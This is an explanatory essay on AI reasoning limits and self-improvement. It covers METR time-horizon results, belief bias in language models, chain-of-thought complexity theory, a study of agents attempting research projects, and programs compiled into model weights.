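In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title is its main message. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, so the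 exact figures deserve some caution.

The same update reports weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Failures like these have little to do with mistakes made over many steps.

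Written reasoning probably accounts for much of the progress on long tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, estimates that Astra's 50% time horizon without a chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough at best because it uses different tasks from METR's and Astra got nearly all of them right.

Performance on METR's tasks may also overstate reliability at work. Few of the tasks penalise a single mistake, whereas in many jobs one deleted database or one wrong payment can outweigh a week of good work. METR acknowledges this limitation, and Witkin cites it in criticising the benchmark in *Against the METR graph*. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its own research work show such a gap between benchmark performance and reliability at work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task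 that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

Even if an AI system had a 50% horizon of a 40-hour work week, it would be unclear how much work someone could safely hand over without checking it. The 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant failure rate, or about 2 minutes with k = 0.6. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

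## Comparing deliberate reasoning

People can reason badly even with plenty of paper, unlimited time and someone to check for slips. Many would accept the argument "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines", because cars do have engines. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The flaw is easier to see in another argument of the same form, "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects". Both examples come from *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025), which tested whether language models accept such arguments.

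### Three ways to reason badly

Keith Stanovich distinguishes three reasons human reasoning fails. Some people never start to deliberate, and accept the argument because they notice that cars have engines. Others stop and think but lack the right concept, which here is that an argument is invalid if another with the same form has true premises and a false conclusion. Still others know what to do but lack the capacity, which is unlikely with two premises but common with ten.

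The remedy for a failure of deliberate reasoning depends on its cause. A reminder to check their answer helps people who don't start deliberating, teaching helps those who lack the relevant concept, and simplifying the problem helps those who lack the capacity to work through it. For a language model, the equivalents are turning on chain of thought, training it further, and giving it more computation. A model's training text probably contains more logic and statistics than any one person has encountered, but that doesn't guarantee the model will use them.

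Sotala argues that limited computational capacity causes some biases. The argument rests on a 1998 finding by Stanovich and Richard West that more intelligent people are less prone to certain biases. But intelligent people may also have learned more statistics, or be more willing to check their first answer, and either would produce the same correlation. The correlation could also be weak. A correlation of −0.3, for example, would leave 91% of the variation in bias between people unexplained.

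Stanovich and West later found that several biases, including being swayed by an irrelevant number, had little or no relation to intelligence. They tested only humans, so we can't infer from their results what a thousand times more computation would do.

### How many steps fit into an immediate answer

A model that answers immediately can use only a fixed number of layers, which is enough for some problems however long the input gets, but probably not for others.

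Suppose someone flips a light switch 1,000 times. Whether the light ends up on depends only on the number of flips, so a machine can count different parts of the sequence at the same time. Now suppose someone lines up five different cups and swaps two of them at a time, 1,000 times. The order of the swaps now matters. A machine can still save time by combining the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at once, and then repeatedly combining the results in pairs. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, but each doubling of the number of swaps adds a round, so a model with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few for this method.

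In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much written steps help. Without them, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems if it has enough gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs. Tracking the cups lies outside TC⁰ if two particular classes of problem are different, as most researchers believe they are.

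Nobody has proved they are different. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that TC⁰ might even contain every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The limits on immediate answers are therefore unproven, though widely believed.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
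|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Also any problem of tracking a fixed set of states, such as the order of the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

Researchers prove the positive results by showing how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step, including the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. To read the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to work out where the machine is, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

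*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves similar results for more familiar tasks, including arithmetic expressions, linear equations and dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also require a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention, and a real model can make an error at any step of a long chain. The limits on immediate answers concern inputs of unlimited length. A million swaps can be combined in only 20 rounds, which might fit into a model with 80 layers. If such a model loses track after 30 swaps, its training is a more likely cause than the limit the theorem proves.

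People have much the same limit. Nobody can see the final order by glancing at a list of 1,000 swaps, but a patient person can find it by working through them one at a time.

The theory also weakens Riedmiller's argument that language models need a separate symbolic component for System 2 reasoning, since a transformer that writes out enough steps can in principle do without one. It doesn't resolve her other concern, that a model may add small numbers correctly but fail on slightly larger ones because it never learned a general method.

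### Do models believe what they want to hear?

Belief bias is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. It is one of several content effects, in which the subject of a problem changes how well people reason about it. Another appears in Peter Wason's card task, where people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but they do much better when it is about something like the legal drinking age.

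Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models showed similar content effects in both Wason's task and syllogisms (arguments with two premises, like the one about cars). *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes several later studies with similar results. In one, models choosing between conclusions favoured the plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises.

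Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 160 arguments. They wrote 40 originals, then made versions with nonsense words such as "blargs", versions with the premises reversed, and versions with both changes. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the difference was 47 points.

Those figures exaggerate the bias, because the test contained unequal numbers of valid and invalid arguments in each group. The paper's totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agreed were invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they conflicted were valid. A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of content, would therefore get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, and would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points.

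If a model accepts a fraction a of valid arguments and rejects a fraction r of invalid ones, regardless of their content, this effect should produce a difference of 52.4 × (r − a) points.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments rejected | Measured difference | Difference expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | 100% | 8 | 4 |
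| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 91% | 32 | 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 100% | 28 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 98% | 47 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 46% | −14 | −25 |

On this calculation, the average belief bias across all 14 models falls from 10.8 points to about 4. The true figure may be higher, since half of the arguments used nonsense words, which nobody could believe or disbelieve. The calculation also changes how to read the 28 points for Qwen, a reasoning model. The model rejected more than half of the valid arguments, apparently regardless of their content, so its score seems to reflect that tendency rather than a failure of deliberation to eliminate belief bias.

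Four of the models had accuracy above or very close to 99%, and their accuracy differed by less than 2 points between the two kinds of argument. They probably hadn't just memorised textbook examples, because they gave nearly the same answers when nonsense words replaced the real ones. Prompting models to think step by step made no significant difference, but the prompt also required a one-word answer, so models had little chance to write out any steps.

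A newer competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11, fixes the problem of unequal numbers. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), it uses 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. A model that called everything invalid would do equally well whether logic and belief agreed or conflicted. The scoring also penalises bias by dividing accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the size of the content effect, so an effect of 1 cuts the score by about 40%.

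*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) uses a language model to translate each argument into logical symbols and a separate program to decide whether the argument is valid. The program checks only the logical form, so beliefs about the subject matter can't bias this step, though the model could still translate an argument wrongly.

### Inheriting a bias without its cause

A model could have picked up belief bias by copying people's mistakes. It could also have developed the bias without seeing any mistakes, because people usually write arguments for things that are true. From such text, a model would learn that a true conclusion often goes with a good argument.

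Research on the internal workings of models is consistent with either explanation. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world. A model may therefore have the right method and still get the wrong answer.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on invented facts, such as that all blargs are blue, and then testing whether it accepts bad arguments for those facts. The model couldn't have copied a bias about blargs from people, because nobody has ever argued about them.

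Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) go further in *Shared Minds*, arguing that human and artificial cognition work through comparable mechanisms. They draw on 363 articles and include shared biases among the parallels. But they set out to support the view that the two are very much alike, and their narrative review can't be used to estimate how often models and people make different mistakes. Models and people can also make the same error, such as forgetting a carry in arithmetic, for different reasons.

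### Deliberating for too long

When a model doesn't deliberate, a user or developer can easily fix that by turning its reasoning on. Getting the amount of reasoning right is harder. In Apple's tests, for example, reasoning didn't help on small puzzles.

Extra thought can also make answers worse. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it corrects 10% of its wrong answers and changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. One round of reconsidering would then raise its accuracy on hard questions from, say, 60% to 63.4%, but lower its accuracy on easy questions from 95% to 94.6%. If the model keeps reconsidering, its accuracy on both kinds of question approaches 10/11, or about 91%.

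A model has to recognise which of its answers are doubtful to stop at the right time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that current models succeed at tasks more often than before but are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded. This weakness matters more in a project lasting several days, because the model has to decide many times whether to continue, start again or stop.

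### Two research projects

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data have changed from what a model expects. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for its own tokens, rented chips and access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

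The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented machines and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed before the results were known expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

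The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and concluded that the kind of solution it was looking for did not exist. It kept to that conclusion although it still had 110 hours before the original deadline.

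Both agents could also get AI reviews of their drafts, including from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the copy would have accepted a good one.

This looks most like a failure to start deliberating, because the agents worked hard on details but never seriously reconsidered the whole plan. A lack of concepts doesn't explain it well, since the same model could identify the problems when it acted as a reviewer. The agents also had more than half of their token budgets left. Kirgis's coauthors disagree about the cause, and some would call it a lack of creativity or a fixation on early conclusions.

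In trial runs, agents with reasoning switched off skimmed earlier research and wrote much worse papers than those with it on. At the highest reasoning setting, agents often ran out of time, so the main experiment used the second-highest.

A second run of the data question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar weaknesses but the opposite problem with money. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly or write the paper.

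This is a small study, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The study has no human baseline. The original authors spent months on their papers, and a researcher given six days might not have written a publishable one either.

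### Which failures look human

People often settle on an idea too early and then defend it, and they struggle to follow a long sequence of steps at a glance. Writing helps both people and models follow the steps, but the agents wrote a great deal and still settled on ideas too early and defended them.

The agents' poor sense of time looks more peculiar to models. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text how much a person can do in an hour, although a model can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If so, models have inherited another human limit whose original cause doesn't apply to them. The Qwen model also erred differently from people, who usually accept whatever sounds true. It rejected more than half of all valid syllogisms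 and accepted almost no invalid ones.

Belief bias has mostly faded in the best models, at least on short syllogisms. The tendency to get stuck on engineering problems has mostly faded too, judging by the two research projects. In both cases a program can check whether the model succeeded, which makes it easy to train models to do better. It is much harder to check automatically whether a researcher was right to abandon an idea after 14 hours, so this kind of judgement may improve more slowly.

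## Judging whether a program has become part of an AI's thinking

A program can check a model's answers during training, and it can also do some of the reasoning itself, as a calculator does. Since people have calculators too, such a program gives an AI system a cognitive advantage only if the system can use it in a way that people can't.

### The case for new mental machinery

Most people can see at a glance that a cup is in front of a plate, but find a textbook geometry problem hard. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation, because the brain reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from flat patterns of light. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom explains that vision feels easy because dedicated machinery in the brain does this work unconsciously. He suspects that similar machinery supports language, music and social life. People have no such machinery for engineering, programming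 or business strategy, so they rely on what he calls "clunky general-purpose cognition". A mind with specialised machinery for these subjects would have a big advantage.

Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a mind could have a sense for code, much as people have a sense of sight. He thought such a mind might program better than people even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive. According to Sotala, this sense would have to recognise the same algorithm in two different programs, just as people see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, although the light reaching the eye differs. His example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program finds a number in the sequence by calling itself to find the previous two, while another starts at the beginning and keeps adding.

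This example also shows why the idea is difficult. To find the 50th number, the simplest version of the first program makes about 40 billion calls, while the second does about 50 additions. A sense that showed only that the programs were the same would hide the difference that matters most to anyone running them. Vision can discard most details because one patch of wall is much like the next, but changing one character can break a program. And no procedure can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. A sense for ordinary code could still be useful, as vision is despite optical illusions, but the AI would have to check some of what it perceived by deliberate reasoning.

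Sotala extends the argument to any mental module, a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. Specialising helps because many problems that are intractable in general have fast solutions in special cases. He adds that improving a module that designs modules would have an especially large effect. Whether each new module adds less than the last is a separate question.

Sotala also gives the example of children learning to count. At two, children understand "one" but no other number word. They learn "two" six to nine months later and "three" some months after that, and then soon work out counting in general. An intelligent person with no grasp of number couldn't think about mathematics, so a new module might make possible some kinds of thought that people have never had. But children learn to count without anyone redesigning their brains, which suggests that ordinary learning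 can supply some modules. A language model may have developed a few during training, perhaps including one for code.

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could write new programs and make them part of its deliberation. He compared this to Garry Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search programs that contributed to his intuitive perception of a chessboard. Kasparov would see that a move was bad without reading a chess program's evaluation on a screen.

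### How a language model adds

An AI system doesn't have a calculator built in, even though it runs on a chip that does arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, shows this by tracing which internal features of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku led to its answer when it added 36 and 59. Two main paths worked at the same time. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

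Together these are enough to determine the answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. The chip did billions of exact additions and multiplications to produce this answer, but none of them was 36 plus 59.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the method schools teach, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned this explanation from human text, and learned separately to produce correct sums. This suggests that a language model can be as wrong about its own methods as people often are about theirs, although Yudkowsky had hoped that artificial minds would be better than people at observing their own thinking.

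Other models seem to have learned other methods. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small model on binary addition and multiplication. They concluded that it converted the digits into an internal representation of their value, did the computation there, and converted the result back. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a method based on trigonometry. In each case, the model learned its method in training rather than getting it from the chip.

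A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to work out a two-digit sum, but not a 40-digit product. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that when small Llama 2 models multiplied numbers of two to five digits, they gave the correct first digit an average probability between 0.72 and 0.92. The paper suggests that the models may round the numbers internally, such as by treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400. Rounding doesn't help with the middle digits, which depend on nearly everything else in the calculation.

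### One multiplication without a program

Suppose an AI system working on a longer problem needs the exact product of two 20-digit numbers, which has 39 or 40 digits. If the system uses the model from earlier that writes 48 tokens a second, and each token holds three digits, writing the product takes 14 tokens, or about 0.3 seconds. But a model that answers immediately will almost certainly get some of the digits wrong.

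The model could instead do the long multiplication in its chain of thought. This takes 20 × 20 = 400 multiplications of single digits and about as many additions, or roughly 800 steps. At GPT-5's rate of one mistake in 9,800 steps on long sums, the model would get the product right about 92% of the time. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of one in 540, it would do so only 23% of the time.

At ten tokens a step, the calculation takes 8,000 tokens and nearly three minutes. That length is plausible, since *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation. A program can avoid the delay and the risk of error.

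### From outside tools to compiled weights

There are at least five ways to connect a program to a model, and they differ in how closely they tie the program to the model's processing.

**A tool called through text.** As in the earlier example of 47 × 86, the model requests the product from a calculator. An ordinary processor handles 64 binary digits at a time, so numbers of this size need only four multiplications and a few additions, which take billionths of a second. Writing the request, starting the program and copying the product into the answer might take about a second altogether, which is nearly all the delay. The main risk is that the model copies a digit wrongly or doesn't call the program at all. Gemini sometimes failed to call it when adding long numbers.

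**Tool use learned by reinforcement learning.** The call works the same way, but the model has learned when to make it. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times during training. In ten attempts it multiplies the numbers without help and gets the wrong answer. In the other six it calls a calculator, and five of those attempts succeed. The training algorithm makes the choices in the five successful attempts more probable, including the decision to call the calculator. It usually excludes the tokens of the calculator's reply, because the model didn't write them. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning to train o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, to decide when to use tools as well as how. Such a model can call a program in the middle of a chain of thought, read the result and change its plan.

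**A library of self-written skills.** The model writes a program, tests it, and saves it with a description so that it can find the program again. Voyager, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, built such a library without changing the model's weights. For the multiplication, a skill could compute the product and insert it into the final document, which would remove the risk of the model miscopying it. The delay is about the same as for a tool, plus the time to find the skill.

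Sotala expected that as soon as one digital mind had mastered a skill, it could share it with all the others. Skill libraries also make such sharing easy. Program code provides the common format that Bostrom thought it would need, so a quite different model can use the same skill.

In *OccamLLM*, Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues (2024) connected a Llama 3 model to a second, symbolic network that works as a calculator. The model's internal states, which are lists of numbers, determine which calculation the network carries out. The result is ready within the time the model takes to write one token, about 0.02 seconds at 48 tokens a second. The combined system got 100% of single operations right, including multiplication, square roots and logarithms.

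An earlier version of the paper claimed only that the system was on par with GPT-4o using a code interpreter on these operations, but the final version claims it did better. Either way, the system adds little accuracy beyond what a good tool provides. A calculator of this kind would also need a suitable number format to multiply 20-digit numbers. The standard 64-bit format for decimals keeps only about 16 significant digits, so it would get the size of the product right but lose more than half of its digits.

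A program can be compiled into a transformer's weights so that it runs as part of the model's normal processing. Researchers have tried this in several ways, mostly with models that can't also hold a conversation.

### How a transformer can run a program

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns programs written in a language called RASP into transformers. RASP's basic operations mirror what the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer do. Tracr works out which weights carry out each operation, so the transformer needs no training. Each resulting model does only one task and has no knowledge of language.

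Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, built a transformer that can run different programs without new weights. The input contains the program, a memory and a scratchpad. In the simplest version, every instruction names two memory addresses, A and B, and an instruction C. The transformer carries it out in four moves:

1. Attention copies the instruction and the values at A and B to the scratchpad.
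2. The feed-forward part subtracts the value at A from the value at B.
3. Attention writes the result back to B.
4. If the result is zero or less, the transformer goes to instruction C next. Otherwise it goes to the next instruction in order.

For example, if A holds 3 and B holds 5, B becomes 2 and the program continues in order. The output then becomes the input for the next instruction. This one type of instruction is enough to express any computer program, and a longer program needs more passes through the transformer but no more layers. Giannou and colleagues also allowed more powerful instructions, and everything they built, including a calculator, needed 13 layers or fewer. The choice of program still matters, because multiplying two 20-digit numbers by repeated addition would take at least 10^19 additions. The program would have to use something like long multiplication instead.

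Work in 2026 has made this approach faster and more general. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes a transformer that runs programs and records each step as tokens. According to *Loom* (2026), it has seven layers and accepts programs in WebAssembly, a format that web browsers can run. Ordinary attention would compare each new step with every earlier one, which becomes slow in a program with millions of steps. In this design, each attention key is a pair of numbers, or a point on a plane. The best match for a query always lies on the outer boundary of the points, and a search along the boundary takes about log t comparisons after t steps, or about 20 after a million steps.

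Loom instead keeps both the program and its memory in a block of fixed size, so the amount of stored data doesn't grow as the program runs. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives a construction that does one round of long multiplication at each step and writes the updated values into the chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) generated 10,000 pairs of random Turing machines and inputs to test its constructions. It converted the 20% to 30% that gave usable output into transformers and checked the tokens those transformers produced.

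These results show that transformers can run programs reliably, which theory already made likely. They don't show that a language model can use such a program while thinking about something else. *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey from January 2026, noted that researchers could compile only small programs with a limited range of operations.

### A calculator inside a working language model

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) comes closer to an integrated program. It compiles arithmetic into two language models without training, and the models keep their other abilities. The method lengthens the list of numbers that represents each token and does the calculation in the added part, while the original weights work on the original part. Granite 4.2 3B had 2,560 numbers per token and gained 1,140, and Qwen 3.5 4B gained 2,555.

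On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the Qwen version made no mistakes and the Granite version got 99.17% right. Granite's few errors disappeared when the circuit used a more precise number format. Even a compiled program can make mistakes, because a model's internal numbers are approximate and a small rounding error can change a carry. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples gave only 42% and 62% accuracy. In 98% to 100% of tests, the altered models could also do a sum in the middle of a sentence and then continue writing it.

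This is a preprint by a single independent researcher. The paper limits multiplication to pairs of numbers with about seven digits in total, so the circuit handles at most 12 products of single digits, while multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400. A larger circuit might be possible, but it would need more added numbers and more precision. If one worked, the model could write the product of two 20-digit numbers in about 0.3 seconds.

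| How the system multiplies | Delay | Accuracy | What the model can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.3 seconds | Close to zero | Only the answer |
| Written long multiplication | About 3 minutes | 23% to 92% | Every step |
| Tool called through text | About 1 second | Nearly perfect if it calls the tool and copies correctly | The request and the result |
| Self-written skill | About 1 second | As good as the skill | The program, the request and the result |
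| Calculator driven by internal states | About 0.02 seconds | Exact if the format holds 40 digits | The result |
| Program compiled into weights | Perhaps 0.3 seconds | Untested at this length | The result |

The delays are rough estimates for the same imagined model, and the step error rates come from long additions. Even so, the biggest improvement comes from using any exact program. Moving the program from a tool into the weights saves less than a second and may reduce accuracy.

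A compiled circuit is also harder to inspect than a skill. A model can read a skill's code, make it print intermediate results and correct it. A compiled circuit's intermediate results exist inside the model, but the rest of the model hasn't learned to use them. Tzamos's design is an exception because it writes out every step as tokens. Compiled circuits are also harder to share, since each has to fit a particular model. Sah built different circuits for Granite and Qwen because the two models split numbers into tokens and move information between tokens differently.

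A program inside a model's weights can still work much like an outside tool. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes projects that compiled a processor and a file system into Qwen models, and it compiles a second neural network's calculations into a model's weights in the same way. In the paper's design, the model receives the compiled network's output as ordinary tokens in its context window, just as it would receive a calculator's, and a separate program outside the model still directs the process.

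### People with computers

A person with a computer can also multiply 20-digit numbers exactly. Typing in the 40 digits and checking them might take 20 seconds, compared with about a second for a model with a tool. The AI system's advantage over this person on one multiplication is therefore small, and it is only in speed.

The gap matters more when a problem needs many calculations and each depends on a judgement about the last. At 20 seconds each, a thousand such calculations would take a person more than five and a half hours. They would take a model about 17 minutes with a tool, or 20 seconds with a calculator driven by internal states, plus the time to make the judgements. If the calculations need no judgement in between, the advantage disappears, because the person can also write a program that does all thousand at once.

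Sotala says that organisations can't design new mental modules. A company's tax department resembles a module in some ways, since it specialises in one kind of information and the rest of the company can rely on its answers. But employees have to put their questions into words and wait for a reply, so the department is more like a slow tool than a module.

Bostrom's argument was about a kind of understanding that goes beyond quick answers. A person watching a weather simulation on a screen can take in only a small part of it at a time and may miss a subtle error elsewhere. An AI with a module for weather might notice the error as easily as people notice a missing tooth in a smile. None of the systems described here has been shown to do this, so for now the objection holds against most of the claimed advantage, and only the advantage in speed remains.

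### Editing a trained network

An AI can't give itself new modules if it can't change its own network. Even engineers rarely know what changing a given weight will do, because each ability is spread over many weights. Yudkowsky pointed out that a small random change to a neural network usually makes it only slightly worse, while a random change to ordinary code usually makes the program crash. This makes networks easier to train but no easier to understand.

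Sah's results suggest that it is much easier to add new numbers for a module than to make room for it among the model's existing ones. Attempts to fit the circuits into the original 2,560 numbers got only 8% to 51% of the arithmetic right or damaged the model's other abilities. The paper's mathematical explanation is that if a model uses every direction in its internal space, clearing some of them always loses information. Adding numbers avoids this problem and doesn't require the designer to understand how the rest of the model works.

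Replacing a method that a model already has seems harder. *Arithmetic Without Numbers (Draft)*, a write-up of an experimental project called Rune, set out to find the mechanism a Llama model was using for arithmetic, replace the unreliable part with exact computation, and let the model continue as if it had done the calculation itself. The project identified the operation and its operands from the model's internal values, without reading the prompt, but did not show that the model could then continue naturally. According to *Rune article companion*, part of the difficulty is that even a correct product inside the model still has to be output one piece at a time, starting with the first digits.

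Sotala suggests that a digital mind wouldn't need to understand itself if it could test changes on thousands of copies and keep the ones that help. This is feasible for arithmetic, where a program can check millions of answers. It would be much harder for a module for business strategy, because a test could take years and luck would affect the result. People have also designed the compilers so far, although an AI system that writes good code could presumably use or improve them.

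The difficulty of editing is therefore a bigger problem for changing how a model already thinks than for adding circuits. It is hardly a problem for skill libraries, which don't change the weights.

### Knowing when to use a module

Even a perfect module helps a system only when the system recognises that it needs it. If a model calls a perfect calculator for 90% of long multiplications and gets 5% of the others right on its own, its overall accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Since the calculator is already perfect, any improvement has to come from the model, for example through better judgement about when to call it.

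A module can also start when it shouldn't. The text "7-2" might be a subtraction, a football score or part of a date. Sah found no false starts in 11,134 tests on text outside the circuit's intended use. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, which here is about one in 3,700. At that upper limit, a model that handled a million such passages a day would still have about 270 false starts. Real text may also contain difficult cases that the tests left out.

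Harder problems give no obvious cue to use a calculator. A question about how many eggs fit in a warehouse contains no multiplication sign, so the model must work out that it should multiply and which numbers to use. Reinforcement learning can teach this because failing to multiply leads to wrong answers, but it teaches only what the training problems reward. If training doesn't penalise unnecessary calls, the model may use a calculator even to add 2 and 3.

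### Signs of integration

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that something outside the head can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They counted the notebook as part of his memory because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. On this view, whether a program is part of an AI's thinking depends on how the AI uses it, regardless of whether the program is in the weights.

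An AI probably doesn't have to trust a program automatically for the program to be part of its reasoning, because programs have bugs and models send them the wrong inputs. A better sign is that the AI's trust depends on whether the result makes sense. Researchers could look for this by interfering with a program and watching what the system does.

| What the researcher does | Mere access | Integration |
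|---|---|---|
| Sets a task that doesn't mention the program | The system waits for an instruction | It uses the program where it helps and leaves it alone elsewhere |
| Slightly alters a result | Later reasoning stays the same | Later reasoning changes to match |
| Replaces a result with an absurd one | The system accepts it | It checks the input or runs the program again |
| Makes each call slower or more expensive | The system was calling it only once, at the end, so little changes | It has to plan differently, because results were guiding its next steps |
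| Gives a related task the next day | Someone has to set the program up again | The system finds and uses it |

In the multiplication example, the researcher could change the fifteenth digit of the product. The system couldn't detect the change without repeating the calculation, so its later results should change too. If the researcher instead returned a number with 25 digits, a system with a rough estimate of the product should reject it. Asking the system whether the calculator feels like part of its thinking would be much less informative, since Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't correctly describe how it had added two numbers.

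No single sign is enough. Sah's circuits start on their own at the right moments, but the paper's results don't show whether the models would flag a wrong product. A reasoning model that has learned to call tools during its chain of thought could show most of the signs, even though its calculator runs on another machine. So could a model with a skill library, which also has a way to pass the last test. These systems arguably have integrated programs already, at least for tasks like those they trained on.

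They still fall short of Yudkowsky's Kasparov, whose programs would change how the board looked to him. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, comes closest. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search program examines where they lead. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search selected, which gradually improves the network's initial assessment of a position. But DeepMind's engineers wrote the search and connected it to the network in advance, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a mind that could write and connect such programs itself whenever it met a new kind of problem.

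## Weighing the argument that better architectures bring shrinking gains

Even if an AI system could write and connect new modules for itself, each one might help less than the last. People who doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively often expect this, and call it "diminishing returns". The phrase covers three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

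### Three ways for gains to shrink

Suppose a team improves an AI system's architecture three times. Improvements are getting harder to find if the first takes one month, the second two months and the third four. Improvements are adding less intelligence if the system's score on an ability test rises by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. Added intelligence is having less effect on the world if each further 10 points leads to fewer discoveries than the 10 before.

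Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a system can finish, so its usefulness could keep growing while its test scores level off.

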